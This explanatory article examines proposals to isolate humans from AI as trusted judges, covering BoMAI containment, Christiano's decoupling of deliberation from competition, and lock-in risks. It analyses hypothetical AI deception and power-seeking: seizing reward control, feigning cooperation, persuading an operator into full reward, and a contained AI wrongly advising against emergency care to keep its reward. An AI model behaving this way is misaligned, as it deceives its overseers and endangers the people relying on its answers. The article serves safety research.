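# Whether isolated humans can serve as a trusted resource during risky periods of AI development

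## What is the proposal, and what period is it meant for?

Some people who write about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have suggested isolating a group of humans, for a fixed time, from the influence of AI systems, from outside pressure, or from both. The group would then serve as a trusted resource, meaning that others could rely on its judgement without having the AI systems in question check it. The proposal is meant for a period when AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, is still unsolved. Versions of it range from passing remarks to a design with a mathematical proof. There is no public record of anyone trying a complete arrangement of this kind, so the case for it rests on argument, formal models and evidence from related settings.

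Suppose a dozen people spend a year in a closed facility with food, a library and a computer that has no network connection. The computer runs an AI system that is better than any of them at most intellectual work. The company that built the system wants to connect it to the outside world, and only these twelve people may decide whether to allow that and on what terms. They can type questions to the AI and read its answers on a screen. They cannot phone a colleague, follow the news or consult another AI, and nobody outside can offer them money, threaten them or tell them that a rival company is about to go first.

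The facility is a composite. It joins pieces of separate proposals, and the pieces do not fit together as well as the picture suggests.

### Who is kept from what

Isolation can apply to the AI or to people. Isolating the AI is called containment, and means running it so that it can affect the world only through a few controlled channels. People can be isolated from the AI, from the outside world, or from both. A channel is any route by which information passes between the isolated people, the AI and the outside world, such as the screen or the person who delivers the food.

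*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) gives an unusually exact design for containment, first proposed in the same researchers' *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). The computer is in a sealed room with one door, and the AI can only print a limited string of text on a screen. A human operator in the room types text back, along with a reward between 0 and 1. The AI aims to maximise only its reward within the current episode, and pressing the button for the door ends the episode before the door opens. The operator has to be inside because the AI could influence the outside world through anyone who has read its messages.

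This operator is cut off from the world but has closer contact with the AI than anyone else. The reverse arrangement would be people who keep their jobs, families and newspapers but choose not to talk to advanced AI models. Their isolation would be incomplete, because what a model wrote could still reach them through an article or a colleague they trust.

Proponents see three jobs for isolated people. An operator gives a contained AI its tasks and judges its answers, one at a time. Deliberators work out over a long period what should be done, such as which risks are worth taking or what values future AI systems should serve. The unexposed reserve consists of people who avoid talking to advanced AI models so that others can later compare their judgement with that of people who did.

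No one can be an operator, a deliberator and a member of the reserve at once. Operators need contact with the AI to be useful, but a member of the reserve who questions it can never rejoin the reserve, because a conversation can't be undone. Deliberators would probably want an AI's help with their hard questions, and each piece of help opens another channel of contact. The twelve people in the facility are trying to be both operators and deliberators, and they can no longer be a reserve.

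### What "trusted" means here

These people are trusted in the sense that the system they judge does not steer their errors; they need not be wise or infallible.

Suppose an inspector misses one faulty part in twenty. If the supplier has no idea which faults slip through, sending bad parts is a poor bet, since nineteen out of twenty come back. If the supplier has learned which faults the inspector overlooks, it can send only those, and a 95 per cent detection rate protects nobody. The inspector is equally careful in both cases. Adding inspectors runs into the same difficulty. Three who each miss one fault in ten, independently of one another, will all miss the same fault about once in a thousand. If the supplier trained all three, they may miss it together about one time in ten. (Real people share blind spots even when no one has trained them, so one in a thousand is flattering.)

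Outside parties with a stake in the decision can also bias a judge. A judge who owns shares in the company, for example, will tend to err towards approval even when no AI is involved. Some versions of the proposal therefore isolate judges from the outside world as well as from AI.

By this standard the operator in the sealed room is not much of a trusted resource. Cohen and colleagues write, "Having a human in the loop is not a safety measure". The human is there because some tasks, such as judging whether an argument is any good, have no automatic score. The AI has an incentive to give convincing answers, and correct answers earn more reward only to the extent that the operator can tell them from incorrect ones. Any safety the design offers comes from the AI's incentives, because anything it persuades the operator to do outside the room will happen after the episode's rewards are settled.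 If the humans themselves are to be the safeguard, there must be some other reason to trust them, presumably that their contact with the AI is restricted or forbidden.

### The intermediate period

The proposal is meant for the period when AI systems are capable enough to be dangerous but nobody can yet show that they are safe. Before then, people can check AI systems by ordinary means and survive the mistakes. Afterward, if the period ends well, people can consult AI systems they have good reason to rely on, so nobody needs to be isolated.

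*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an analysis of whether AI could make institutions permanent, describes much the same situation without using the term. According to the paper, people know less about how to predict and control advanced AI systems than they do about how to predict and control other humans. An adequate solution is probably achievable with enough time and effort, but the paper leaves open whether anyone will achieve it. If developers keep building more capable and more numerous systems without one, humans could lose power permanently. The period could therefore end well or badly, and isolation is meant to make a good ending more likely.

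The period has no clear beginning or end. No agreed test marks its start, and its end depends on somebody accepting a demonstration of safety. An AI may well have helped write that demonstration, and if so, one would want it judged by people whom the AI had not influenced.

### The risks, and what isolation does about each

An AI might mislead the people who oversee it. Cohen and colleagues review the argument that a sufficiently capable reward-learning agent would do best by seizing control of its reward, and could keep that control most securely by neutralising anyone able to interfere. Such an agent would have reason to look cooperative until it could act. Containment prevents it from acting if the barriers hold, which they did not always do in 2026, and sealing in the operator stops it from acting outside through that person. Neither measure stops it from giving the operator a false answer.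 Cohen and colleagues accept this because people can find the fault in a bad answer, learn from it and come back better prepared. That works only if they find the fault before acting on the answer irreversibly. Their reply also concerns a theoretical algorithm that is far too demanding to run, so it is reasoning about incentives, and nobody has tested it on a working system of that kind.

Persuasion is a separate danger because it can change the standards people use to judge, as well as individual judgments. Manipulation here means changing someone's beliefs or choices by means they would reject if they understood them. *Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, a published dialogue between davidad and Alfour, who both work on AI risk, gives a working definition of the extreme case, a "superpersuasive" system that could talk nine in ten people into most actions in under five minutes. Weaker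 persuasion could also be dangerous. Someone who works with a model every day for two years might end up with different values and be unable to say when they changed. Asking that person whether anything went wrong would not help much, since they would answer according to their new values.

The unexposed reserve is the remedy for this slow version. In the dialogue, for example, davidad takes the view that large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have grasped a natural concept of the good. If he is right, alignment is much easier than many people feared. But someone the models had merely talked into that view would report it just as sincerely. People who had never talked to the models could help show whether the conversations produce the view. Somebody would have to record both groups' opinions beforehand, because people who refuse to talk to AI models surely differ from enthusiasts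 to begin with. A gap between the groups would also not show which was right, since the exposed group may have learned something.

Competition is a different kind of risk because it can force people into hasty decisions even when no one has deceived or manipulated them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect firms that keep strict human oversight of their AI systems to lose ground to firms that hand over control. A manager may be right to ask for another month to think and still lose the market. Isolation relieves the deliberators of this pressure because their income and standing do not depend on a quick answer. This relief is the core of the argument for separating deliberation from competition. However, everyone else remains under pressure, and if rivals act while the deliberators are still thinking, the option they are considering may no longer be available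 when they give their advice.

Isolation does almost nothing about gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence without any takeover. Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and, less visibly, these systems have always needed people to function. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of economic output, and around 60 per cent of output goes to labour, a share that has been stable for over a century. Businesses cannot ignore human wants for long when people are both their workers and their customers.

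Once AI does the work more cheaply, that hold weakens. Wages fall, and household spending falls with them. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. These effects also reinforce one another, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit shaping law and public opinion in favour of replacing more. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative form of this loss of influence, in which people may stay rich while their share of economic influence shrinks, from an absolute form, in which AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials and they struggle to meet basic needs.

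Kulveit and colleagues consider methods for aligning individual AI systems insufficient, because every system in this scenario may be doing just what its owner asked. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Twelve incorruptible people in a closed facility would not change any of the incentives behind it. They could recommend a tax or a law, but people outside would have to enact it while they still had the power to.

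This argument is based on incentives rather than measurement, though expert opinion offers some loose support. In a canvass by Imagining the Digital Future (2026), a research centre at Elon University, 56 per cent of the experts expected AI, once it is significantly more advanced, to "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activities and decisions. That phrase covers both product recommendations, which influence decisions, and outright control, so the result tells us little about how many of the experts foresee disempowerment.

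The remaining risk is lock-in, where a decision or a set of values becomes practically impossible to reverse. *AGI and Lock-in* defines it more carefully, saying that a feature of the long-term future is locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty about it before then and far fewer outcomes have any real probability afterwards. Examples include human extinction and a point after which all powerful actors hold values from a much narrower range than before. Past institutions drifted because they depended on humans, who die, change their minds and pursue their own interests. AI systems at least as good and as cheap as any human at every task could remove that dependence. An institution could store its goals with digital error correction, keep copies in many places, and reset any system whose values had shifted. The paper concludes that such an institution could pursue its goals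 for at least millions of years if it had most of the world's economic and military power behind it. This conclusion is about feasibility and doesn't address how likely anyone is to do it.

Isolation is meant to keep irreversible choices away from people who are hurried or under influence, but it could itself make a choice irreversible. *AGI and Lock-in* lists always doing what a particular group of humans would have wanted as one goal that an institution might preserve forever. It also describes institutions that only certain people's decisions can alter. Giving twelve people sole authority over a question comes close to this. If their answer binds everyone and no one may reopen it, the result is lock-in, even if they deliberated without haste or outside influence. Whether others can revise the answer seems to matter at least as much as how well the group was protected while reaching it.

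### How it differs from a pause

Isolation covers one group of people and perhaps one AI system. It does nothing to stop criminals from using AI for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons, or another company from running a dangerous system without containment. Readers can therefore easily confuse the proposal with a pause in AI development, or assume that it includes one.

A pause stops or slows work on more capable systems, while isolation limits who and what can influence a few people. Operators need a running AI, so they would have nothing to do if a pause switched everything off. An unexposed reserve can stay isolated while development continues at full speed, which is probably when it is most useful. Deliberators, by contrast, may need a pause, or some equally strong protection for choices not yet made, because a careful answer that takes five years is worth little if rivals settle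 the matter in the second year. A pause does not require isolated people. In 2026, for example, AI companies halted some training to strengthen their safeguards. During such a pause, the public and the overseers can still talk to existing models every day.

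## Why might people shut away from AI be trusted more than others?

People could deliberate without a pause if something else kept them competitive while they thought. In 2021, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano based an argument on this possibility, calling the goal "decoupling deliberation from competition". His is probably the fullest case for expecting sheltered people to reach better conclusions than people who have to compete. It is an argument about incentives, and no experiment supports it.

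### From competition to shelter

Christiano uses "deliberation" to mean people working out what they want by thinking, learning about the world, arguing with one another, settling disagreements and getting better at all of this. Competition covers making money, racing to build infrastructure, campaigning, advertising and fighting wars.

The argument starts from the claim that competition changes the people who take part. A community that has to win will favour members and beliefs that help it win. It will hand decisions to whichever AI is available first, because waiting puts it at a disadvantage, and it will adopt ideologies because they spread well. For example, a newspaper that loses readers every time it prints a dull correction will, after some years, employ people who don't care much for corrections, though nobody there decided that accuracy was unimportant. A community with time to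 deliberate would delegate to an AI only once it trusted the AI's judgement more than its own. Christiano expects AI to make competition faster and more complicated, which leaves less time to deliberate.

Christiano thinks the obvious remedy, a temporary stop to competition, would be hard to achieve. To pause properly, his two imagined rivals, Alice and Bob, would have to give up fighting and any economic development that might put one of them ahead later. A pause would also shift power between them. If it made weapons or AI less valuable, for example, whoever had more of these would lose most and would have reason to resist. He doesn't dismiss the idea, but he considers it uncertain and distant enough that people need a stopgap.

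His stopgap is to let the competition continue but keep it from affecting the deliberation. Without AI, Alice and Bob can manage this only in part. They can promise to think things over after the competition ends, but years of competing will have changed them by then. With AI, they could have their AI systems earn money, fight if necessary and keep them safe, and later tell those systems how to use the influence they had accumulated. Eventually Alice and Bob's own efforts would add so little that they would lose nothing by staying out of the competition. Their conclusions could still be wrong, but would depend on the reasons they had considered and hardly at all on who was winning or which views help in a fight.

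Christiano also gives a reason to keep the deliberators from hearing the news. Alice and Bob would find it easiest to promise each other decent treatment while neither knows who will end up more powerful. If the competition moves faster than their talks, one of them may become far more powerful before they agree on anything, and would then have less reason to promise. So they might quickly make a small agreement to isolate themselves from the result until they reach a better agreement. Delegates from two rival states would presumably bargain differently after reading that one state had pulled far ahead. Christiano admits this is a pretty weird approach and that he has no real answer to the underlying problem.

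### The protector has to be aligned already

All of this assumes that the competing AI systems are aligned, meaning that they want to keep Alice and Bob safe and will hand the influence back when asked. Christiano acknowledges this and presents alignment as a step towards decoupling. If alignment fails, he expects the opposite of decoupling. The best way to compete would then be to build AI systems that themselves want to compete, and these would end up competing with their owners. Society's values would drift towards whatever goals the most capable systems happened to pursue.

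During the intermediate period, deliberators who relied on an AI for their income, defence and choice of news would be trusting a system that might not be trustworthy. If that system were misaligned, their isolation would help it, since they would have no independent way to discover that it was spending their fortune on something else. The argument is therefore weakest when the AI is not yet trusted, which is when isolated people are supposed to be most useful. They could rely on human guards and donors instead, but they would then be only as safe as humans could make them while their rivals used AI.

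If somebody does solve alignment, the argument is stronger but less needed. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that refusing to hand over control could then be a grave mistake, because people are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an aligned AI could do better on every count. Christiano also expects people to hand over responsibility someday, but he would wait until the AI systems no longer seem crazy. Until then, he wants people to change themselves and their norms slowly, over generations if need be. An AI that does what its user intends also leaves open what the user ought to intend, and people could still be deliberating about that long after the safety question was settled.

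Another objection, from a reader of Christiano's argument, is that in a strange enough situation the sheltered people may not know what they intend, and the AI can't infer it with any confidence. Suppose a rival offers to merge its AI systems with the group's own, and the offer expires tonight. The AI would have to interrupt the deliberators with a deep and urgent question, the kind the arrangement was meant to spare them. The reader expected competition to keep producing such questions until the people were overwhelmed.

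### Keeping up without having decided

An aligned protector must still be able to compete with rivals that know exactly what they want. Christiano calls the claim that it can the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, whatever an unaligned AI might do to shape the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could do something comparable and gain about as much flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide how to use later. The name comes from game theory, where it is sometimes possible to show that a player can do well by supposing that they adopt the strategy their opponent would have used, without anyone copying actual moves.

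Jessica Taylor, another researcher, gave the arithmetic behind it. In her example, unaligned AI systems control 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control 99 per cent. If the humans are divided into 99 equal groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, then by symmetry each group should expect to end up with as much as the AI does. Humans should therefore still hold about 99 per cent at the end.

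The assumption is most plausible for ordinary resources such as money, energy and computers. An AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips needs these first, and so does a group of people who don't know what they want. Any investment that suits the AI will therefore suit the people equally well. This would let the people take their time deciding what they want, but if the assumption is badly wrong, they will lose some of their share of the future each year they deliberate.

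Christiano doesn't believe the strategy-stealing assumption is strictly true. He lists eleven ways it could fail, of which he considers unsolved alignment the most important, and concludes that it is close enough to the truth to work with. One reviewer liked the list but thought it made a better case against the assumption than for it. Another reader pointed out that a hidden AI with 1 per cent of the resources might strike first, and that those with the other 99 per cent could not copy this against an enemy they didn't know existed. Christiano concludes that a large majority doesn't have to copy anything, because it can stop a minority from doing harm. But the majority would have to notice the minority in time, and people who have shut themselves away will not be able to help with that.

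Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, questioned whether an AI that defers to people can keep up with its rivals. He compared it to playing chess against a superhuman opponent. A player may see that the opponent is taking up better positions and still be unable to stop it without letting their own machine choose every move. Christiano replied that people could tell their AI to gather whatever resources the other side finds useful while keeping the people in control. He thought the AI should do no worse than its rivals as long as both it and the people understand the problem. Even if so, the people would have to take the AI's word for much of this, and they could check less of it the more completely they withdrew.

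### Fragile bodies and changeable minds

Two of the eleven failures concern the people themselves. Christiano calls the first human fragility. An AI that cares only about paperclips can threaten to release an engineered plague or ruin the ecosystems people live on, and humans have no exact equivalent to threaten it with, though machines may also be vulnerable because they depend on complicated infrastructure. Human fragility is a particular problem for an aligned AI if its purpose is to do what certain people want, because it needs those people alive to tell it. Housing all twelve of them in one building would give a rival AI a single target.

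Christiano briefly considers putting people in cold storage and reviving them later as an extreme protection. He thinks this is workable, though he says most people would be very unhappy with a world that made it necessary, and he is almost certain that ours won't. Nobody can revive a frozen person today. Storage would shield people from arguments and bribes, but they couldn't deliberate until they were revived. It would therefore suit the unexposed reserve better than the deliberators, provided someone trustworthy decided when to wake them and what to tell them first.

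The second failure is "persuasion as fragility". If an AI's goal is whatever Paul wants, a rival can change what Paul wants instead of killing him, and his AI will then pursue the new wishes. This can happen even if the aligned AI works perfectly, so a better AI is no defence unless it also controls whom Paul listens to.

Christiano thinks there is a straightforward defence, which is for people to talk to one another only in extremely controlled settings that leave little room for manipulation. He also says they may refuse to do this. People might be fairly happy to cut themselves off from something frightening, but giving up contact with other people is much harder. It also harms the deliberation, because other people know things the deliberators don't and help keep the deliberators sane, and the best case for a view often comes from somebody who holds it. But any channel that could bring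 good arguments into the facility could also bring in manipulative ones.

An AI could screen the messages. Christiano thinks recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. An attacker might generate thousands of messages and send the one it predicts will work best, but a defender with the same abilities would make the same prediction and block it. This is fairly convincing when the two are equally capable, provided that everyone can agree on where honest argument ends and manipulation begins. During the intermediate period, however, the most capable systems may be the ones whose messages need screening. The screening would then fall to a weaker AI, or to one that nobody can vouch for. Experiments are needed to find out how far today's systems can actually shift people's views.

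Rivals who worry that they will manipulate each other could deliberate separately, perhaps for a very long time. Christiano accepts that they may then find it hard to meet again, because each has to consider that the other may have become hostile. They might have to show each other detailed records of how they had lived. A reader described the likely result as small communities that still think well among themselves but can't pass on what they have learned, because no outsider can tell it from an attempt at manipulation. This is a serious problem for a trusted resource, because isolation might give outsiders less reason to believe a group's judgement even if it improves that judgement.

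### What competition does for deliberation

Christiano worries that if his proposed decoupling worked perfectly, the resources people end up with would have nothing to do with how well they think. For example, Alice may never consider what she wants, Bob's community may reason so badly that it reaches insane conclusions, and Charlie may be careless enough to build a misaligned AI. Competition would normally take influence away from all of them, but sheltering them from it would let them keep that influence and eventually use it.

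Dai went further and suggested that human deliberation may have progressed this far only because of competition. In his account, today's norms of argument came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid being conquered or to match European living standards. If he is right, few people may know how to deliberate well without that pressure. Dai also asked what would motivate people to keep thinking and talking once AI systems did the competing, since much of it now earns them status, careers, allies and partners. People in a closed facility with a guaranteed income might gain no more from being right than from being agreeable.

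Dai described two ways norms of reasoning could then drift. First, people adopt beliefs, including beliefs about what counts as a good argument, partly as signals, much as they choose clothes, so these norms can change as fashions do, for no particular reason. Second, new technology can disrupt norms without anyone intending it, and he gave cable news and social media as recent examples. Isolation would protect against the second kind of drift, at least from the day it began. It would do little about the first, because a group of twelve can develop its own fashions and would have no outsiders to challenge them.

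Christiano took this to be mainly a disagreement about degree. The hopeful view is that a few people go wrong and competition weeds them out, while the gloomy view is that nearly everyone goes wrong and there would be no progress at all without competition. He saw little evidence for widespread and permanent backsliding. He noted that violence or insecure property plays an essential part in many of the scenarios where societies slide back a long way, and decoupling is supposed to remove both. He also thought careful deliberators could supply some of the discipline themselves, by asking which of their choices would make them lose out in open competition and whether they still endorsed them. Societies could also keep milder forms of competition, such as states competing to be good places to live.

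### Two guesses at the loss

Dai guessed that people could easily lose more than half of the future's potential value by deliberating badly. They might never recover from a bad idea, or somebody might talk them into one, and they would then ask their AI systems to make it permanent.

Christiano guessed that easy failures, meaning those that the wisest people alive today could avoid, would reduce the future's value by about 10 per cent, and that hard ones would reduce it by a further 10 per cent. He thought competition might halve the easy losses but would leave most of the hard ones untouched. On his figures, giving up the discipline of competition would lose about 5 per cent of the future's value. Decoupling is worth that loss if competition would otherwise have done more damage by distorting people's values, but he gave no figure for that damage. If Dai is right about both the size of the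 loss and the role of competition, sheltering people could be a disaster.

Neither man derived his estimate from data. Dai pointed to the decline he had seen around him. People in local policy debates had begun to weigh arguments by the speaker's race and sex. Several people close to him were certain that the 2020 American presidential election had been stolen, and he couldn't talk them out of it. One of them, whom he had trusted with a good deal of his money, feared for his life because he was going to be vaccinated against COVID-19. Dai acknowledged that he had no direct evidence of permanent decline, which would be hard for anyone to obtain.

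These observations suggest that sensible people's reasoning can get worse quickly. They are much weaker evidence about what happens to sheltered people, because everyone Dai described was living in the middle of a political contest, and campaigning is competition by Christiano's definition. The same anecdotes could be a reason to shut some people away from competition.

Christiano's figures are lower because he believed that most people eventually get over bad ideas if nothing stops them. He thought the main danger in the easy category was that someone would lock in a mistaken view before recovering from it, so he leaned towards restricting some kinds of binding commitment that AI might make possible. Dai asked what observation or mechanism led Christiano to expect recovery. The question matters because the gap between 20 per cent and more than 50 depends largely on the answer.

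More recently Dai has become reluctant to give numbers, but he describes himself as about as pessimistic as the philosopher William MacAskill. In a passage Dai quotes, MacAskill estimates that if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be. That figure covers every way the future could fall short, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier guesses about deliberation.

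Dai's recent comments give another reason for keeping some people away from AI. Training an AI takes either enormous amounts of data or feedback that is quick and easy to get, and philosophy and long-range strategy offer neither. AI systems may therefore become excellent at mathematics, coding and persuasion but lag on the questions deliberators care about. They could even slow philosophy down if they are better at producing plausible arguments than at making real progress. People who had never heard those arguments would at least not have been misled by them.

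But Dai has little confidence in unaided people. *Why viatopia is important* discusses MacAskill's idea of viatopia, a state of the world from which society can steer itself towards near-best outcomes. Dai objects to the hope that society can get there by encouraging people to reflect and letting the better arguments win. He says that people disagree about which arguments are better, and that most lack the raw ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect on their values usefully. He also says that much of morality is a contest for status, which people are unwilling to discuss because admitting it lowers their own status. Isolating people from AI would not fix these problems. Dai would pause AI development now and use some of the time to find out how to make AI systems competent at philosophy.

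### Reflection and gut feeling

Christiano's picture ends in what some writers call the long reflection, a period in which humanity works out its values before doing anything it can't undo. A group deliberating while sheltered from AI would be a small version of this. The hope is that years of careful thought would correct the prejudices people start with, though that thought might also lead them away from sound views.

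A commenter put the second view to Dai, arguing that reflection can lead to any conclusion, while basic instincts work as safety checks. Someone may have a grand theory that killing a whole class of people will bring about a golden age, but also a gut feeling that this is wrong. On this view, they should trust the gut feeling. A closed group seems especially vulnerable, since it could argue itself into a monstrous conclusion, one reasonable step at a time, without meeting anyone who was horrified.

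Dai answered that gut feelings were formed in a narrow range of situations and can't be trusted outside it. He imagined someone playing a game on a very powerful computer who finds that it has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. He asked whether the player may switch the game off, whether it matters if they save it first or save it but never intend to resume, and whether it matters if identical creatures live in other copies of the game. Most people stop having a clear intuition somewhere in this series. Leaving the game running isn't a safe default, because it might use up resources that could have done more good. Some of the questions isolated deliberators would face, such as what people owe to AI systems, are more like the game than the massacre.

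Dai later suggested treating instinct and reasoning as checks on each other. This seems sensible for irreversible choices, where a group could refuse to act on any conclusion that still revolts its members after a year. But it doesn't settle which should win when the conflict persists, and the two are hard to separate. Dai has since pointed out that arguments, replies and replies to replies multiply exponentially, and that people need intuition to decide which lines to follow. A group would still need it for this however long it reflected. Philosophers who have read the same literature come to opposite conclusions.

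Instincts also depend on experience, which isolation limits. The journalist Christopher Hitchens said he thought waterboarding was an acceptable interrogation technique, but he quickly changed his mind after accepting an offer to be waterboarded. He must have known beforehand that it was very unpleasant, but the description had not affected him as the experience did. People who have been shut away for years would be judging much of the world from descriptions. Dai replies to this kind of worry that protected people can choose to have the experiences they need once they are ready. But some experiences, such as losing a trade to a machine along with everyone else in town, would be harder to arrange than waterboarding.

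### Which premises could be tested

Researchers could test the claim that competition changes what people value. They could ask people what they value, randomly assign some of them to a contest with real stakes, and ask everyone again a year later. They could also test Dai's fear that people reason worse without competition, at least over short periods. They could give groups hard questions whose answers the researchers already know, and have only some of the groups compete against rivals for prizes. Existing experiments on group deliberation are fairly close to this.

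The claim about screening messages is probably the easiest to check. Researchers could have one AI system write manipulative messages and a second try to flag them, and vary how capable the second is compared with the first. To test whether people will accept controlled conversation, researchers could ask volunteers to live under such rules for some months and count how many leave. To test whether reflection corrects people, they could ask several groups to consider the same unfamiliar moral question without contact with each other. If the groups reached very different conclusions, that would count against the idea. Agreement would be weaker evidence in its favour, because the groups might share the same blind spots.

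Simulated markets could test strategy-stealing for money and investment, but they would provide little evidence about plagues and first strikes. No experiment on the deliberators can settle whether the protecting AI is aligned, because that is the unsolved problem itself. Experiments also can't test the estimates of lost value, which depend on whether people eventually recover from their mistakes. A two-year trial could show that a group's reasoning had got worse, but not that it would stay worse.

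## What does it achieve to seal a human overseer in a room with the AI?

Christiano would isolate his deliberators from the competition while AI systems competed on their behalf. The operator in the sealed room is just as isolated from it but spends the whole time with the AI. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter called their version Boxed Myopic AI, or BoMAI. "Myopic" means that the AI counts only the reward it receives within the current short episode. Together, myopia and the seal are supposed to leave the AI with no reason to seek power in the outside world, but they do much less to protect the operator.

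### The rules of the room

An episode has a fixed number of steps, and at each one the operator answers the AI's message with text and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator leaves early, the computer enters a reward of 0 for every remaining step before the door opens. A time limit keeps the episode from lasting forever. The next episode can't begin until an operator starts it and the door has locked again. The computer has no network connection.

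The AI also learns from a mentor, a person other than the overseer who sometimes takes over for a whole episode and chooses the AI's messages. The more the AI expects to learn this way, the more likely the mentor is to take over, and this probability falls towards zero as the AI runs out of things to learn. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* proves that the AI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. In the discussion under his forum post, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), Cohen explained that the AI doesn't explore by itself because an agent curious enough to learn everything would have to try killing everyone to check that this didn't earn a reward.

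### What the AI maximises

At the start of each episode, the AI picks the world-model it considers most probable. A world-model here is a program that predicts what replies and rewards will follow any given messages. The AI then chooses a policy, meaning a rule for picking messages, that makes this quantity as large as possible:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<i}) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\left[\sum_{j=0}^{m-1} r_{(i,j)} \,\middle|\, h_{<i}\right]$$

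In this formula, $r_{(i,j)}$ is the reward at step $j$ of episode $i$, $m$ is the number of steps in an episode, and $h_{<i}$ is the record of all earlier episodes. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average that the world-model $\nu$ predicts if the AI follows the policy $\pi$.

The sum of rewards ends with the last step of the episode, so influence that takes effect only after the door opens adds nothing to it, even if it brings the AI a fortune or an army. An ordinary reinforcement learner, whose sum includes later rewards, would have good reason to seek both.

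### Three plans compared

Suppose an episode has ten steps, so the AI can earn at most 10. The operator has asked for a plan to cure a disease, and the AI is choosing between three courses of action. (All the numbers are invented.)

If the AI works honestly on the problem, the operator gives it a reward of 0.8 at each of the ten steps. If it seeks power, it spends four steps, at 0.5 each, persuading the operator to leave the room and act on its behalf. The door then opens and the remaining six steps earn nothing, but the AI later gains control of its own reward for a million steps. If it tries to persuade the operator to enter full reward, it spends two steps, at 0.5 each, making its case, then receives 1 at each of the remaining eight.

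| Plan | Rewards in this episode | Total the AI counts | Later reward it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the task | 10 × 0.8 | 8 | 0 |
| Gain power outside | 4 × 0.5, then 6 × 0 | 2 | 1,000,000 |
| Talk the operator into full reward | 2 × 0.5, then 8 × 1 | 9 | 0 |

An AI that took all its future reward into account would seek power. BoMAI ranks seeking power last, but it ranks persuading the operator above doing the work.

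Suppose persuasion succeeds with probability $p$, and an operator who sees through it gives only 0.2 for each of the eight remaining steps. The expected total is then $1 + 8p + 1.6(1-p)$, or $2.6 + 6.4p$, which beats honest work when $p$ is above about 84 per cent. On a harder problem, where honest work would earn only 4, persuasion is the better plan once $p$ passes 22 per cent. The incentive to persuade is therefore strongest on the hardest problems, which are presumably the ones people would build such a room for. One participant in the forum discussion concluded that BoMAI would never solve a problem more difficult than manipulating its operator. Cohen expected manipulation to be quite hard compared with other tasks, but this was a guess.

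The rule about the door can also distort answers. Dai imagined an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. Even if the correct answer is yes, the AI would say no, because a yes would send the operator out of the room and cut the remaining rewards to 0. Cohen accepted that the AI can be made to do only tasks that an operator can reward without leaving the room.

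The formula also doesn't account for side effects. If two answers both earn 8, and one of them will cause a disaster next week, the AI has no incentive either to cause the disaster or to avoid it.

### Why the door isn't enough

The AI acts on its beliefs about how the room works, and it has to form those beliefs from experience. It might believe that its reward is the number the operator types, or that its reward is whatever number ends up stored in the computer's memory. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, both beliefs predict every past reward correctly.

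Under the second belief, power outside the room is valuable to the AI again, because it could trick the operator into starting a process after the episode that eventually changes the stored number. More experience wouldn't correct this belief, because the two beliefs differ only about something that has never happened.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter therefore made the AI's starting beliefs favor world-models that need little memory during an episode. Each model may use only $\ell$ cells of memory to calculate what happens during an episode, but it may use unlimited memory between episodes. The AI gives each model an initial weight proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. If $\beta$ is one half, a model that needs ten more cells than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight.

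This favours the harmless belief that the operator's typing determines the reward. A model based on that belief can stop simulating the outside world while the door is shut and compute later what happened there. A model in which outside events determine the reward has to compute those events before it can output the reward, so it needs more of the scarce memory. In the 2021 version, Cohen and colleagues also count a doubling of a program's internal states as one more memory cell, because a program could otherwise store information in its states without it counting as memory.

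### The theorem

The harmless kind of world-model is called "benign". In a benign model, the predicted rewards for an episode correspond to something in the real world that doesn't depend on outside events the AI caused by its actions in that episode. An AI that plans with such a model sees nothing to gain from influencing the outside world. The main safety result is that

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P\left[\exists\, i_0\ \forall\, i > i_0:\ \hat{\nu}^{(i)} \text{ is benign}\right] = 1$$

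where $\hat{\nu}^{(i)}$ is the world-model the AI considers most probable at the start of episode $i$. In words, there is some episode $i_0$ after which the AI always plans with a benign model, and the probability of this can be brought as close to certainty as anyone likes by making the memory penalty severe enough.

The proof assumes that any accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than a perfectly accurate model. After enough episodes, the AI's preferred model predicts its experience almost perfectly. With a severe enough penalty on memory use, that model very probably needs no more memory than a perfectly accurate one, so it is very probably benign.

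The argument depends mostly on that assumption, the Space Requirements Assumption. Under it, for a small enough error $\varepsilon$, every non-benign model that predicts to within $\varepsilon$ uses more memory than the true one. This is plausible, since modelling a room and the world around it should take more space than modelling the room alone, but it is hard to test. Cohen and colleagues looked at ten simple environments, such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft, for which programmers had posted solutions on a public leaderboard. For each environment, they found the smallest neural network that had scored above the median. The networks for environments described by two to four numbers had between 8 and 24 units in their widest layer, while those for the two largest environments, described by 24 numbers, had 400 and 1,600.

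The trend is in the right direction, but two environments of the same size differed by a factor of four, so size isn't all that matters. The comparison is also between unrelated games, while the assumption is about one environment contained in another. The researchers found no existing data on that case, and they offer the comparison only as a sign that the assumption can be tested.

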